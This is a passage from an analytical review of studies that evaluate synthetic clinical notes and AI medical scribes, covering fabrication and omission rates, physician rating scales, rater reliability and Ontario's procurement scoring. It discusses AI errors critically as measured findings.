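Newer systems give the model more information to write from. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (Wu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) describes Term2Note, which learns from real notes under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can influence the output. Software extracts the medical terms from each section of a real note and can replace them with a similar but altered list, because a rare combination of terms might identify someone. A small language model, trained on about 122,000 real notes, then writes a new note from the terms, one section at a time. It produces four versions, and a second model picks the one with the most predictable wording.

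Two physicians each reviewed 20 of these notes and were explicitly told to look for clinical problems. One found none in nine of the 20 notes (45%), but with so few notes, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. Both physicians thought many of the notes were plausible as discharge summaries and generally well organised. The first mostly reported missing or misplaced sections, conflicting medicines and vague phrasing. The second found more errors in the medical content, including omeprazole labelled as an antibiotic. Because they read different notes, it is impossible to tell whether the second physician was stricter or had worse notes.

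In a separate test, three physicians compared 412 pairs of notes and chose the clinically better one in each. They chose Term2Note's notes in 52% to 54% of the pairs that included them, and a rival method's notes in 12%. If all the kinds of note appeared equally often, the physicians must have chosen the real notes about 80% of the time. Comparisons like these rank the notes but don't show whether the preferred note is safe to rely on.

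Scores were much more favourable for a set of liver-cancer records. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed text to train a model that recommends treatment for the most common kind of liver cancer. They started with about 30,000 cases from an American cancer registry, which records facts such as age, tumour size and survival but contains no narrative. A language model such as GPT-4o expanded these entries into full hospital records, following templates that liver specialists had prepared.

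Three senior liver specialists then scored 140 of the records from 1 (highly unreasonable) to 5 (fully reasonable) on six questions, most of them about whether one part of the record fitted another.

| Question | Mean score | Scores of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the performance status (how well the patient copes with daily life) fit the other fields? | 4.68 | 92.1% |
| Does the Child–Pugh grade (a measure of liver function) fit the blood tests and scans? | 4.72 | 93.6% |
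| Does the entry on spread beyond the liver match the scan report? | 4.92 | 98.3% |
| Do the blood tests fit one another and liver cancer? | 4.93 | 99.5% |
| Is the scan report realistic? | 4.86 | 98.8% |
| Do all the fields add up to one consistent story? | 4.73 | 93.8% |

The overall mean was 4.81, and 137 of the 140 records averaged at least 4 across the six questions. However, 14 records averaged below 4 on performance status, and 11 averaged below 4 on overall consistency. Performance status and Child–Pugh grade had the lowest scores. Neither is among the registry fields the team used, so the language model had to supply both.

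Any two specialists scored within one point of each other 97% of the time, but close agreement is to be expected when nearly every score is a 5. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47. The team reports no scores for real records. Those might have been lower, since real records contain contradictions too, or the specialists might have scored generously.

Wu's physician found problems in more than half of the notes, while 96% of the scores from Cui's specialists were 4 or 5. The liver-cancer records were probably better, because a much larger model wrote them to a tight template. But the tasks also differed. A reader asked to find faults will list a wrong drug class, while a reader asked for a score may take off one point for it, which still leaves the record "clinically acceptable" by the liver team's definition.

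### Contradictions and unlikely combinations

Contradictions are the only errors that a reader can prove from the note alone. If the medication list includes a drug that the hospital course describes as stopped for good, one of the statements must be wrong, although the note may not show which. Finding contradictions takes patience more than expertise, because the two statements may be pages apart. Term2Note produced some even though its model had the earlier sections as input when it generated each new one. Choosing the version with the most predictable wording doesn't prevent contradictions, because each statement can be ordinary on its own.

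Other errors conflict with medical knowledge rather than with another part of the note. Almost any doctor would notice the mistake in calling omeprazole an antibiotic, since it is a drug that reduces stomach acid. Doctors do prescribe it with antibiotics for one common stomach infection, which may explain the model's error. Judging some other combinations takes a more specialised reader.

In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) used two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, to write British mental-health records. They combined features such as age, ethnicity, diagnosis and treatment history into 12,960 patient stories. Each model wrote four kinds of document for every story, for a total of 103,680. Co-author John Baker, a professor of mental health nursing, examined a sample of 192 documents.

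Baker found the structure, the terminology and most of the patients' stories realistic, but many details were wrong, mainly in Llama's documents. Doses of lamotrigine and quetiapine varied without reason and tended to be near or above the top of the recommended range. The models sometimes recommended valproate for a woman of child-bearing age, although doctors should generally avoid this because the drug can harm an unborn baby. Llama repeatedly suggested quetiapine, primarily an antipsychotic, for unsuitable problems such as poor sleep. It also mixed up Section 2 of the Mental Health Act, which allows detention for assessment, and Section 3, which allows detention for treatment. One document proposed three months for a community treatment order, a legal requirement to accept care outside hospital, and Baker thought this unusually short.

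A psychiatrist from another country would probably notice the dosing errors but miss the legal ones. So whether a reader can detect an unlikely combination without a source depends on what that reader knows.

Even an expert can only call most of these combinations unlikely, because some women of child-bearing age take valproate and some real patients are on doses above the recommended range. An odd prescription may be realistic if it appears in one note in a thousand, but it is a fault in the model if it appears in every tenth note, so a reviewer has to read many notes to tell the difference.

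### Missing reasoning and unnatural style

The GPT-3.5 summaries lacked reasoning more than they lacked facts, and the mental-health records had a milder form of the same problem. Llama wrote that one invented patient's depressive episode "was managed with a combination of lithium and antipsychotics". Antipsychotics are a large class of drugs, and a clinician taking over her care would need to know which one she had taken. Another record bases a diagnosis on "a comprehensive evaluation", including laboratory tests, without naming the tests or giving results.

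An experienced reader can detect gaps like these without a source by asking what the next clinician would need. This judgment is less certain than spotting a contradiction. Real notes also leave things out, often because the writer knows that colleagues will understand, and a reviewer may hold a synthetic note to a higher standard. Strictly, a note about an invented patient cannot omit anything, because there is no fuller account of the visit to compare it with.

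Problems of style are the easiest to notice. Baker found referral letters that explained to mental-health professionals what an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, is for, which belongs in a textbook. A care plan contained the words "I, the psychiatrist, have been assigned to provide a comprehensive assessment", which he thought resembled evidence for a court, and some letters were addressed to courts. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it began by telling the model that it was a psychiatrist who needed to write a report. Some documents followed American practice, such as offering psychotherapy first where the NHS would usually begin with cognitive behavioural therapy. A few repeated whole passages or included a reminder that the report was fictional.

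Most of these oddities would not harm a patient. They matter in a review because they show clinicians which notes are synthetic, and clinicians who know that may judge the medical content more harshly.

### Errors that only the original note reveals

Unlike the reviewers discussed so far, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had a source to consult, because the notes in their *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* were rewritten from real ones. Three small models rephrased 4.6 million notes from MIMIC-IV and its predecessor. The rephrased notes still describe real patients, so they offer no privacy protection, but anyone with access to the originals can check them for accuracy.

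For a small sample, Gemini 2.5 split each original note and its rewrite into single facts, then checked each version's facts against the other. The results depend on how reliably a language model can do this. When Llama rephrased notes of more than 2,000 words, the originals supported about 90% of the facts it wrote, but its versions kept only 31% of the originals' facts. Mistral kept 72%. A reader who saw only Llama's fluent, mostly correct version would have had no way of knowing that most of the patient's details were missing.

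The rewritten notes mostly lost fine-grained details. The team trained programs to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and billing group, and these did about as well with rewritten notes as with real ones. Programs that assigned ICD codes, which depend on small details, did clearly worse with the rewritten notes. The rewritten notes also tended to drop mentions of medical devices and specific body parts, and to add more general terms.

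Rephrasing in chunks of about 150 words preserved far more facts, with Llama keeping 79% of those in long notes. The share of its facts that were supported fell only from 90% to 87%. But Llama wrote about three times as many facts, 297 per note instead of 101, so the number of unsupported facts rose from roughly 10 per note to roughly 39. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra errors to missing context, since the model may fill in a detail when the real explanation is in another chunk.

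One author, with a background in medical informatics, sorted a sample of the errors by type. The most common was misread clinical context. The others were wrong measurements, confused timing, and fabricated claims where the original was subtle or incomplete. Some models invented names and dates to fill the blanks left by de-identification, and some mistook blood pressure values for breathing rates.

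A few of these errors would be obvious to any clinician. A blood pressure of 120 recorded as a breathing rate would stand out, because nobody breathes 120 times a minute. But if a model changes last year's heart attack to last week's, or presents a diagnosis the doctors had ruled out as one they had made, the result can be entirely plausible. A model that writes about an invented patient may well misuse clinical language in the same ways, but there is no original to check the note against.

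### Training and testing other systems on synthetic notes

Most synthetic notes are meant for training software, and a medically poor note can still be useful for that. Falis and colleagues added their 9,606 summaries to about 110,000 real ones and trained three coding programs on the mixture. Overall scores fell slightly, but all three programs improved on the rare codes, as measured by F1, which combines how many of a program's codes are right with how many of the right codes it finds. The weakest program's average F1 on those codes rose from 6.6 to 11.9 out of 100. The rephrased notes also raised F1 for the rarest codes, from about 4 to 10. A coding program mainly has to connect a description with a code, so it doesn't matter much that the surrounding hospital stay makes no sense.

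Medical errors in synthetic records matter more when a model is meant to learn medicine from them. If GPT-4o gives patients with large tumours a poor performance status too often, a model trained on its records will learn that pattern as a fact about liver cancer. The specialists' scores can't rule this out, because each record can look consistent even if the overall pattern is exaggerated. Cui and colleagues provided better evidence by testing the trained model on real patients from 12 Chinese hospitals. Given two patients, it correctly predicted which would live longer about 74% of the time, compared with 66% to 68% for the standard staging systems. This supports the trained model but doesn't show that the synthetic records were accurate.

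Some faults show up only when many notes are compared. The mental-health stories covered every combination of the chosen features, so Sharoff and colleagues could compare stories whose features differed only in ethnicity. Llama's stories mentioned marijuana 25 times for White British patients and 1,189 times for Afro-Caribbean patients. There were twice as many Afro-Caribbean stories, so the rate was about 24 times as high. For cocaine, the rate was three to four times as high. Mistral's stories showed a much smaller difference for marijuana. A clinician reading one of these records would find the patient's cannabis use plausible, but a system trained on all of them could learn to associate Black patients with drug use.

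Synthetic notes can also make a test too easy. GPT-3.5 scored an F1 of 48 out of 100 when it assigned codes to summaries it had written, and 15 on real ones. The comparison is uneven because the model had the code descriptions in its prompt when it wrote and coded its own summaries. Still, a hospital that looked only at the first score would have greatly overestimated how well the model codes real summaries. Doctors describe a condition in their own words, or mention only the treatment and leave the coder to infer the condition.

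### A plausible text with the wrong label

Training examples usually come with a label, the answer the system is meant to learn. A reviewer can find the text realistic without checking whether the label is correct. Villagomez-Garcia, Martínez-Miranda and Rodríguez-González (2026) treated realism and label correctness as separate questions in *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes*.

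The researchers had 374 short texts from first interviews at a Mexican mental-health service. Specialists had placed each patient in one of four categories after a full interview and a standard risk questionnaire: 279 had attempted suicide, 48 were planning it, 36 had thoughts of it, and 11 showed no suicidal behaviour. To get more examples, they gave GPT-4o one sample text from each category and had it write about 7,000 more.

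Five clinical psychologists then read a mixture of 20 real and 20 synthetic texts, with two psychologists reading each text. They judged whether a patient could plausibly have given those answers and chose the category they thought the patient belonged to. The team reports no figures on either question for the synthetic texts, only the reviewers' observation that most of these texts fitted their intended category.

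The results for the real texts show that that impression can establish little. Specialists who saw only the text chose the right category 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four equally common categories. They recognised suicidal behaviour in 13% of their readings of texts from patients who had it. This is unsurprising because a typical text records that the patient wants to feel better, has a quick temper and is afraid of losing her mother. The real labels came from the interview and the questionnaire, and the text preserves very little of either.

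Invented patients were never interviewed, so each one's label is the category that the researchers asked GPT-4o to write about. The label is useful only if real people in that category give similar answers. If the psychologists found the synthetic texts easier to match to their labels than the real texts, that would be a bad sign, because it would mean that GPT-4o had added clues that real patients don't give.

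The team kept all 11 real texts without suicidal behaviour for testing, so every example of that category used to train its program for detecting suicidal behaviour came from GPT-4o. The program recognised only 9% of the real texts without suicidal behaviour. Its overall accuracy was 86%, about the same as if it had labelled every test text "suicidal behaviour". Programs trained without synthetic texts also struggled because real texts from different categories share so much content, so the synthetic texts may not be the main cause of the poor results. Villagomez-Garcia and colleagues want to collect many more real interviews with people who are not suicidal so they can train the program without relying on GPT-4o for that category.

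## Eleven AI scribes and human note-takers scored on the same visits

Researchers who test AI scribes, unlike those who test synthetic records, can ask clinicians to write notes from the same recording and then score the human and AI notes together. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, did this with 11 AI scribes. Ashok Reddy and colleagues published the results in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026.

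### Five staged visits

The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study that used audio recordings of five standardised primary-care visits. Trained actors played the patients, according to Federal Practitioner. The 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from the recordings. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. NEJM Clinician reports three clinicians and six raters for each visit, which accounts for all 30 raters but only 15 of the 18 clinicians.

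The raters used a modified PDQI-9. The original scale has nine items, each scored from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The modified version drops the item on whether the note is up to date, which means little for a single staged visit, and adds two items with AI in mind, freedom from hallucination and freedom from bias. The other eight cover whether the note is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. "Synthesised" means that the note reflects an understanding of the patient's condition and describes the plan of care correctly. With ten items, the total score ranges from 10 to 50.

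The news report *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026) gives the study's average scores for all five visits.

| Visit | Sound | Human notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | Loud background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse care manager | No added difficulty | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
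| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Patient and clinician with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The first three gaps are statistically significant and the last two are not. Human notes averaged 41.2 across the five visits and AI notes averaged 32.6. The back pain visit accounts for more than half of that difference. Without it, the average gap falls from 8.6 points to 4.9.

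Noise probably caused much of the scribes' shortfall on the back pain visit, since people are often better than speech recognition software at following a voice through background noise. But the team recorded each visit under only one set of conditions, so there is no quiet version of that visit for comparison. Sound also can't explain all the results, because the scribes scored 5.6 points below the clinicians on the heart failure visit, which had no added difficulty, and did better on both visits with accents. Recording one conversation and then adding noise to a copy would separate the effect of noise from that of the visit itself.

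An average of 20.3 across 11 products could mean that they all did badly or that some failed completely. If six had produced nothing usable and scored 10, the other five would have averaged about 33, roughly what the scribes scored on the heart failure visit. A clinic choosing a scribe would want to know which, but the team's contracts prevented it from interpreting the results for individual vendors.

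The AI notes scored lower on all ten qualities. HealthDay (2026) gives the largest deficits as 1.23 points for thoroughness, 1.06 for organisation and 1.03 for usefulness. The deficit was 0.9 for freedom from hallucination and 0.7 for freedom from bias. Reddy and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the weaknesses were broad. It may also have arisen because raters who disliked a rambling, incomplete note marked it down on everything, including qualities unrelated to length or completeness. The items may overlap too. In the version that Australian researchers later printed, the bias item also requires that the note contain only information verifiable from the transcript, so one fabrication could lower a note's scores for accuracy, freedom from hallucination and freedom from bias.

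The clinicians wrote from a recording with no next patient waiting, which was easier than writing notes in a clinic. Reddy and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. But the clinicians were not professional scribes, who might have written even better notes. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, pointed out to Federal Practitioner that the raters saw unedited drafts, not the corrected notes that would enter a chart.

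In an editorial accompanying the study, Aaron Tierney and Kristine Lee of the Permanente Medical Group in California wrote that the findings might "generate some pause" about AI scribes, but they wanted future studies to test the products in real clinics, include patients' opinions, and define how much each quality of a note matters. The modified scale gives all ten qualities equal weight.

### A vendor's product on real visits

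In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) found almost no gap between the scores of AI and human notes. They took 97 recordings of real outpatient visits from the database of Suki, which sells an AI scribe. The visits covered general medicine, paediatrics, obstetrics and gynaecology, orthopaedics and cardiology. Suki's software wrote one note for each visit, and a specialist who had not been there wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two reviewers from the specialty, who also had the recording and transcript, scored both notes without knowing which one the software had written.

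The specialists' notes averaged 4.25 out of 5 and Suki's 4.20, equivalent to about 42.5 and 42 out of 50. The version of the scale used for these scores also has ten scored items, but "appropriate for specialty" and "fair" replace the items on hallucination and bias. Reviewers answered a separate yes-or-no question about hallucination.

The averages are close because the software's strengths offset its weaknesses. Suki's notes were more thorough (4.22 against 3.80) and slightly better organised, but much less succinct (3.72 against 4.40). They also scored lower for accuracy (3.98 against 4.13) and internal consistency. Doctors could choose differently based on the same scores, depending on whether they want a complete record or one they can read quickly.

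The reviewers found fabrications in 31% of Suki's notes and 20% of the specialists'. *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study of Australian general practice, offers an explanation for the high human figure. Its raters also marked human notes down for hallucination. One doctor had recorded a high body mass index when the conversation mentioned only weight, and another had listed a liver function test after telling the patient only that they would do some blood tests. The transcripts don't support either statement, though the doctors who wrote them may have known they were right. Palm's specialists, however, had not been at the visits, so anything they added was an inference. A yes-or-no question counts a harmless inference and an invented diagnosis equally, so the two percentages don't show which notes were more dangerous.

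Palm's reviewers preferred Suki's note overall 89 times and the specialist's 74 times, and had no preference 26 times. A split of 89 to 74 could easily arise by chance, but preferences differed sharply between specialties. Reviewers chose Suki's note six times and the specialist's 26 times in obstetrics and gynaecology, compared with 83 and 48 times in the other four specialties combined. A single specialist wrote the human notes in each specialty, and those in obstetrics and gynaecology averaged 4.75 out of 5. In an earlier version of the paper, Palm and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of that specialist's skill from the effect of the specialty itself.

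All five authors list Suki as an affiliation and disclose commercial relationships with the company, which paid part of the publication fees. The paper states that the funder had no role in the study's design or analysis, which is hard to reconcile with the affiliations. The authors published results unfavourable to their product, including the higher fabrication rate. The conflict of interest matters more for earlier choices, such as which recordings to use.

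### Why the gaps differ so much

Human notes scored almost the same in both studies, 41.2 and 42.5 out of 50, while the AI notes scored 32.6 and 42. The studies used different raters and differed on two of the ten items, so the comparison is rough. Still, the software's input seems like the first place to look for the cause of the gap between the AI scores.

Palm's team screened 930 visits and found 126 eligible. They excluded recordings that were too poor to transcribe or that contained details that could identify the patient. The Veterans team used noise and masks in its recordings. The difference in sound alone could explain much of the difference in results, given how much the back pain visit contributed.

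Scores also depend on which products are tested. The Veterans scores average 11 scribes, presumably including weak ones, while Palm and colleagues tested one that its own developers had tuned. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026) tested two scribes at a Veterans simulation centre in February 2025. One averaged 38.3 out of 50 and the other 33.1. The simulations deliberately included interpreters, family members and noisy interruptions.

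The 16 specialists who took part in Brunner's simulated visits also scored the notes. They rated cardiology notes at 32.0 and neurology notes about nine points higher, although with so few specialists that difference could be due to chance. Neurology notes depend heavily on conversation, whereas the cardiologists wanted earlier scans and test results that the scribes could not see. The specialists also reported errors that would be hard to find without having been at the visit. One note gave the patient's allergies as "none" when nobody had asked. Another named multiple sclerosis as the diagnosis when the neurologist was still considering several possibilities.

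The conditions in which people write their notes also affect the comparison. Foo and colleagues had two experienced general practitioners conduct four simulated consultations and type their notes on a laptop, as many doctors do, while four AI scribes listened. Three other practitioners watched the videos and scored every note on the same modified scale that the Veterans raters used. The doctors' notes averaged 38 and the four scribes' notes between 40 and 45. The overall difference was not statistically significant and there were only four consultations, but the AI scribes scored higher, the reverse of the Veterans result. A doctor who is examining a patient and deciding what to do has less attention left for the note than a colleague who works from a recording and has plenty of time.

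The right human baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Notes written without time pressure show how good a note from that conversation could be. To find out whether a scribe would improve a clinic's records, researchers need the notes the clinic's doctors write on an ordinary day. Palm and colleagues thought the doctor who conducted the visit, given time to write an ideal note, would probably produce a considerably better one than either of those they tested.

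All of these results also come from software that is now old. Palm's notes date from October 2024, and the paper already describes them as somewhat outdated. Foo and colleagues expected new models to be released before their study was published.

### How far two raters agree

The comparisons depend on scores reflecting the note more than the person scoring it, and the evidence that they do is mixed. When the developers of the PDQI-9 tested it in 2012, they reported an intraclass correlation of 0.83. This measure usually runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that differences between notes, rather than between raters, account for most of the variation in scores. During development, raters could read the patient's whole history and took seven to ten minutes per chart.

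In 2017, researchers at an emergency department in Melbourne published a much worse result. They were comparing the quality of human scribes' notes and notes that doctors typed themselves. Two members of staff independently scored each of about 220 notes on the original nine-item scale, which has a maximum of 45. The correlation between their totals was 0.07, so one rater's score was almost useless for predicting the other's. One note received 18 from one rater and 41 from the other.

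The Melbourne team then picked four notes as examples of good and poor quality and had all nine raters score them. The scores did not differ significantly between the notes, so they did not distinguish the good notes from the poor ones. The raters had no training with the scale, spent about three minutes on each note, and could see only that one consultation. One rater gave every note a 4 for accuracy, explaining that it was impossible to judge without having been at the visit.

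However, raters who scored a note highly on one of the nine items, such as organisation, tended to score it highly on the others, such as accuracy. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93. The same tendency could have produced the even spread of deficits in the Veterans study.

Giving raters a source seems to help them agree on some qualities. Foo's three raters had watched the consultations, and their averaged scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.88 for thoroughness and 0.75 for accuracy, but only 0.30 for freedom from hallucination, 0.08 for synthesis, and close to zero for freedom from bias. The averaged total scores had a reliability of about 0.56, which by the standard formula corresponds to about 0.3 for a single rater. One rater gave the doctors' notes an average of 27, and another gave them 46. Foo and colleagues suspect that raters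 favoured notes resembling the ones they would write themselves.

Raw agreement can hide this weakness. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, seven resident doctors used eight PDQI items to rate AI summaries of 31 calls about heart attack patients. Pairs of residents gave the same score 62% of the time, but their weighted kappa averaged only 0.19.

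Palm and colleagues, by contrast, reported high agreement on most items, with averages from 0.68 in cardiology to 0.88 in orthopaedics. But they used a different statistic, called rWG:

rWG = 1 − (observed variance of the ratings / variance expected from random ratings)

Raters who picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would produce a variance of 2. If one reviewer scores a note 4 and the other scores it 5, the observed variance is 0.5, and rWG is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. Palm and colleagues count an rWG above 0.7 as high agreement.

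Now suppose that two reviewers don't read the notes at all and toss a coin each time to choose between 4 and 5. They match half the time, for an rWG of 1, and differ by one point the other half, for an rWG of 0.75. Their average is 0.875, as good as the best specialty in Palm's study, although their scores have no relationship to the notes or to each other. A high rWG shows that reviewers used the same part of the scale. To show that they agreed about which notes were better, the team would have needed a correlation or a kappa as well. (One of the cardiology reviewers was a consistently hard grader, which lowered rWG there but did little harm to the comparison, because the same two people scored both notes from every visit.)

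Random disagreement between raters tends to average out over many scores, so it is unlikely to explain why the 11 scribes scored 23.5 points lower than clinicians on the same recording. But with raters this inconsistent, Palm's gap of 0.05 on a five-point item is very weak evidence about which note a doctor should want.

Some researchers have changed the scale to make it easier to apply. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of notes from the Veterans system, left out "useful" because its definition, "the note is extremely relevant", was too ambiguous to score. The study added 18 concrete items that two people are more likely to agree on, such as whether the note contained a medication list and the reason for the visit.

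### How a dangerous note earns a high total

Adding up the scores would be a problem even if the raters agreed perfectly. Suppose a specialist tells a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate once a week, but the draft says once a day. Taking a weekly dose every day can be fatal. The rest of the draft is excellent, so a rater who misses the mistake gives it 50 out of 50.

A rater who catches the wrong instruction and gives the note the lowest mark for accuracy, but full marks elsewhere, scores it 46. If the rater also counts the instruction as a hallucination and gives the lowest mark there, the total is 42, still higher than the average for clinicians' notes in the Veterans study. A correct but slightly dull note that earns 4 on every item gets 40, so the scale ranks the dangerous note above the safe one. If only one of six raters notices the mistake and gives the dangerous note 42, while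 the others give it full marks, its average is 48.7.

Palm's results show a similar dilution. The reviewers found fabrications in 31% of the software's notes and 20% of the specialists', but the average accuracy scores differed by only 0.15. The overall averages differed by a third as much, because they also included nine other items, among them a fairness item on which nearly every note did well.

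A minimum score for accuracy would prevent some of this if raters notice the errors. Reporting serious errors separately would be better, because good organisation could not then offset them.

### Ontario's two test conversations

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, also added up points to choose which AI scribes doctors could buy. It scored vendors out of 530, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points (4%), while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%).

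A vendor needed 371 points in total to be approved, with no minimum score on any single criterion. It could have scored zero for accuracy, security and controls against bias and still been approved, because the other criteria were worth 437 points. The 20 approved vendors averaged 405 points overall and 12 out of 20 for accuracy, so the average vendor would have passed even without its accuracy points.

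For the accuracy score, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, two bodies that helped design the process, compared the resulting notes with what the recordings contained. The auditor went through their comments and found at least one kind of inaccuracy for each of the 20 approved products:

- Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
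- Nine fabricated information or added steps to the treatment plan, such as a referral for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Some notes contained "no masses found", or recorded anxiety, when the conversation had covered neither.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two conversations, and six of them had gaps of this kind in both.

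These are counts of products, so "twelve of 20" does not mean that scribes get the drug wrong in 60% of visits. All the products worked from the same recordings, so one unclear drug name could have caused most of the twelve errors. Two conversations are also too few to rank the products, and no clinician wrote notes from the same recordings for comparison.

The test was lenient in one respect. Vendors ran the recordings on their own premises and submitted the notes with a signed statement that they had not edited the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result, so errors in the notes are hard to dismiss as bad luck.

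A reader may notice a wrong drug because it doesn't fit the diagnosis, but can't tell from the note alone that a patient's low mood has been left out.

### What doctors and officials replied

Doctors who use scribes, and others who favour them, objected that the tests were out of date. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk said it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated, and that newer systems were better. Henry Li, an Edmonton emergency physician who helped develop a scribe, made the same point to Glauser (2026) in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*.

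They are probably right that the counts overstate the errors of current products. The auditor examined the procurement records and did not run the recordings again, so the report contains no evidence about the software now in use. But the criticism of the scoring still applies, because a purchasing process that lets a product pass with no points for accuracy would also pass an inaccurate one built on the newest model.

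They also objected that clinicians are supposed to read these notes before using them. Falk said that every serious deployment assumes this review, and Li stressed that physicians remain responsible for verifying each note. Stephen Crawford, the provincial minister responsible, told CP24 (*Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*) that the errors had arisen in testing and that doctors make the final decisions about prescriptions. This is a reasonable account of who is responsible, but the quality of the draft still matters because the physician has to catch every error in it.

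Some doctors who use scribes argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that the press had focused on the hallucinations, when the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified claims about themselves mattered more. For example, 11 of the 20 approved vendors had supplied no outside audit or certification of their security.

Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, saying its mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, which would stop vendors from passing with zero for accuracy, as they could before, and to consider live demonstrations. The auditor's office will check progress after two years and again after five, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research group.

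OntarioMD had issued guidelines telling doctors to review the notes, but the software didn't require them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended adding such a confirmation, though a doctor could still give it without comparing the note with the conversation. Supply Ontario said it would work with vendors to find out whether the change was feasible.

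## Doctors marking errors sentence by sentence and rating the harm

Reviewers can mark each sentence separately instead of giving a total score. Asgari and colleagues used this method in what they believe is the largest manual check of machine-written clinical notes to date. Fifty doctors checked the 12,999 sentences in 450 notes against the transcripts used to write them. They found 191 sentences (1.47%) that the transcripts did not support, which the team calls hallucinations. The notes also left out clinically relevant content from 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

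The transcripts came mainly from PriMock, a public collection of mock primary-care consultations. The team ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, changing the prompt or the steps of the process and recounting the errors. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the notes, except in one experiment in which clinicians wrote them.

### From a sentence to a risk score

The doctors were volunteers who earned £5 per note. Most took a short online course and had to pass a questionnaire before they could start. Two doctors reviewed each note. For every sentence, software highlighted the most similar passages of the transcript, and each doctor decided whether the transcript supported the sentence and typed a reason. Each doctor then went through the transcript in the same way, looking for relevant facts that the note lacked. If the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with over 20 years of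 experience decided.

An average note had 29 sentences and its transcript 110, so £5 paid for about 140 judgments. Doctors paid by the note have a reason to hurry, and the highlighting makes it easier to do so. Suppose a patient mentions her metformin early on and says ten minutes later that she has stopped taking it. If the software highlights only the first remark, a hurried doctor will accept "takes metformin", and so may the second doctor, who sees the same highlight. If both accept it, the senior clinician has no disagreement to settle. The paper doesn't report how often the two doctors agreed.

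Doctors graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and as minor otherwise. In an earlier version of the paper, Asgari and colleagues printed some of the labelled sentences with the reviewers' reasons. "No other significant symptoms" was a major error because the patient had reported tiredness and feeling hot. An urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had mentioned was also major. Invented advice to keep taking Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, was minor. The major omissions included the fact that a patient with chest pain smoked two packs a day, and an instruction to call back immediately if a pregnancy test was positive.

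The categories overlap. One example sentence, which suggests that smoking may have worsened a patient's cough and breathlessness, is listed both as an invented fact and as an invented cause. One reviewer gave the reason "not explicitly mentioned but accurate".

Two authors then reviewed all the labels and scored the possible harm, using a grid adapted from safety rules for medical devices. The grid combines how often an error occurs with the worst injury it might cause to give a risk score from 1 to 5.

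| Share of notes with the error | Brief minor injury | Lasting minor injury | Severe injury, recovery expected | Death or permanent incapacity | The same, for several patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 60–90% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 10–60% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1–10% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 1% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

An error that could kill a patient and appears in one note in 25 (4%) scores 3. A brief inconvenience in nearly every note also scores 3. A hospital might well want to treat these two differently, so the score is more useful alongside the two judgments that produced it. A single experiment also can't place an error in the bottom row, because one occurrence in 25 notes is already 4%.

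All the authors, including the chief executive, worked for Tortus AI, a London company that sells an AI scribe. The starting prompts came from its product, and the company now advertises the method as part of every deployment. The paper lists these jobs but declares no competing interests. The doctors who labelled the sentences were volunteers, which limits the company's influence on the raw counts, but company staff settled the disagreements and scored the harm.

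### Inventions in the plan and gaps in the history

Of the 191 unsupported sentences, 82 stated something nobody had said, 56 denied something established in the consultation, 33 mixed up separate topics, and 20 gave a cause that the doctor had not given.

The doctors graded 84 of the unsupported sentences (44%) as major, compared with 286 of the omissions (17%). Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true per error. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major unsupported sentences by more than three to one.

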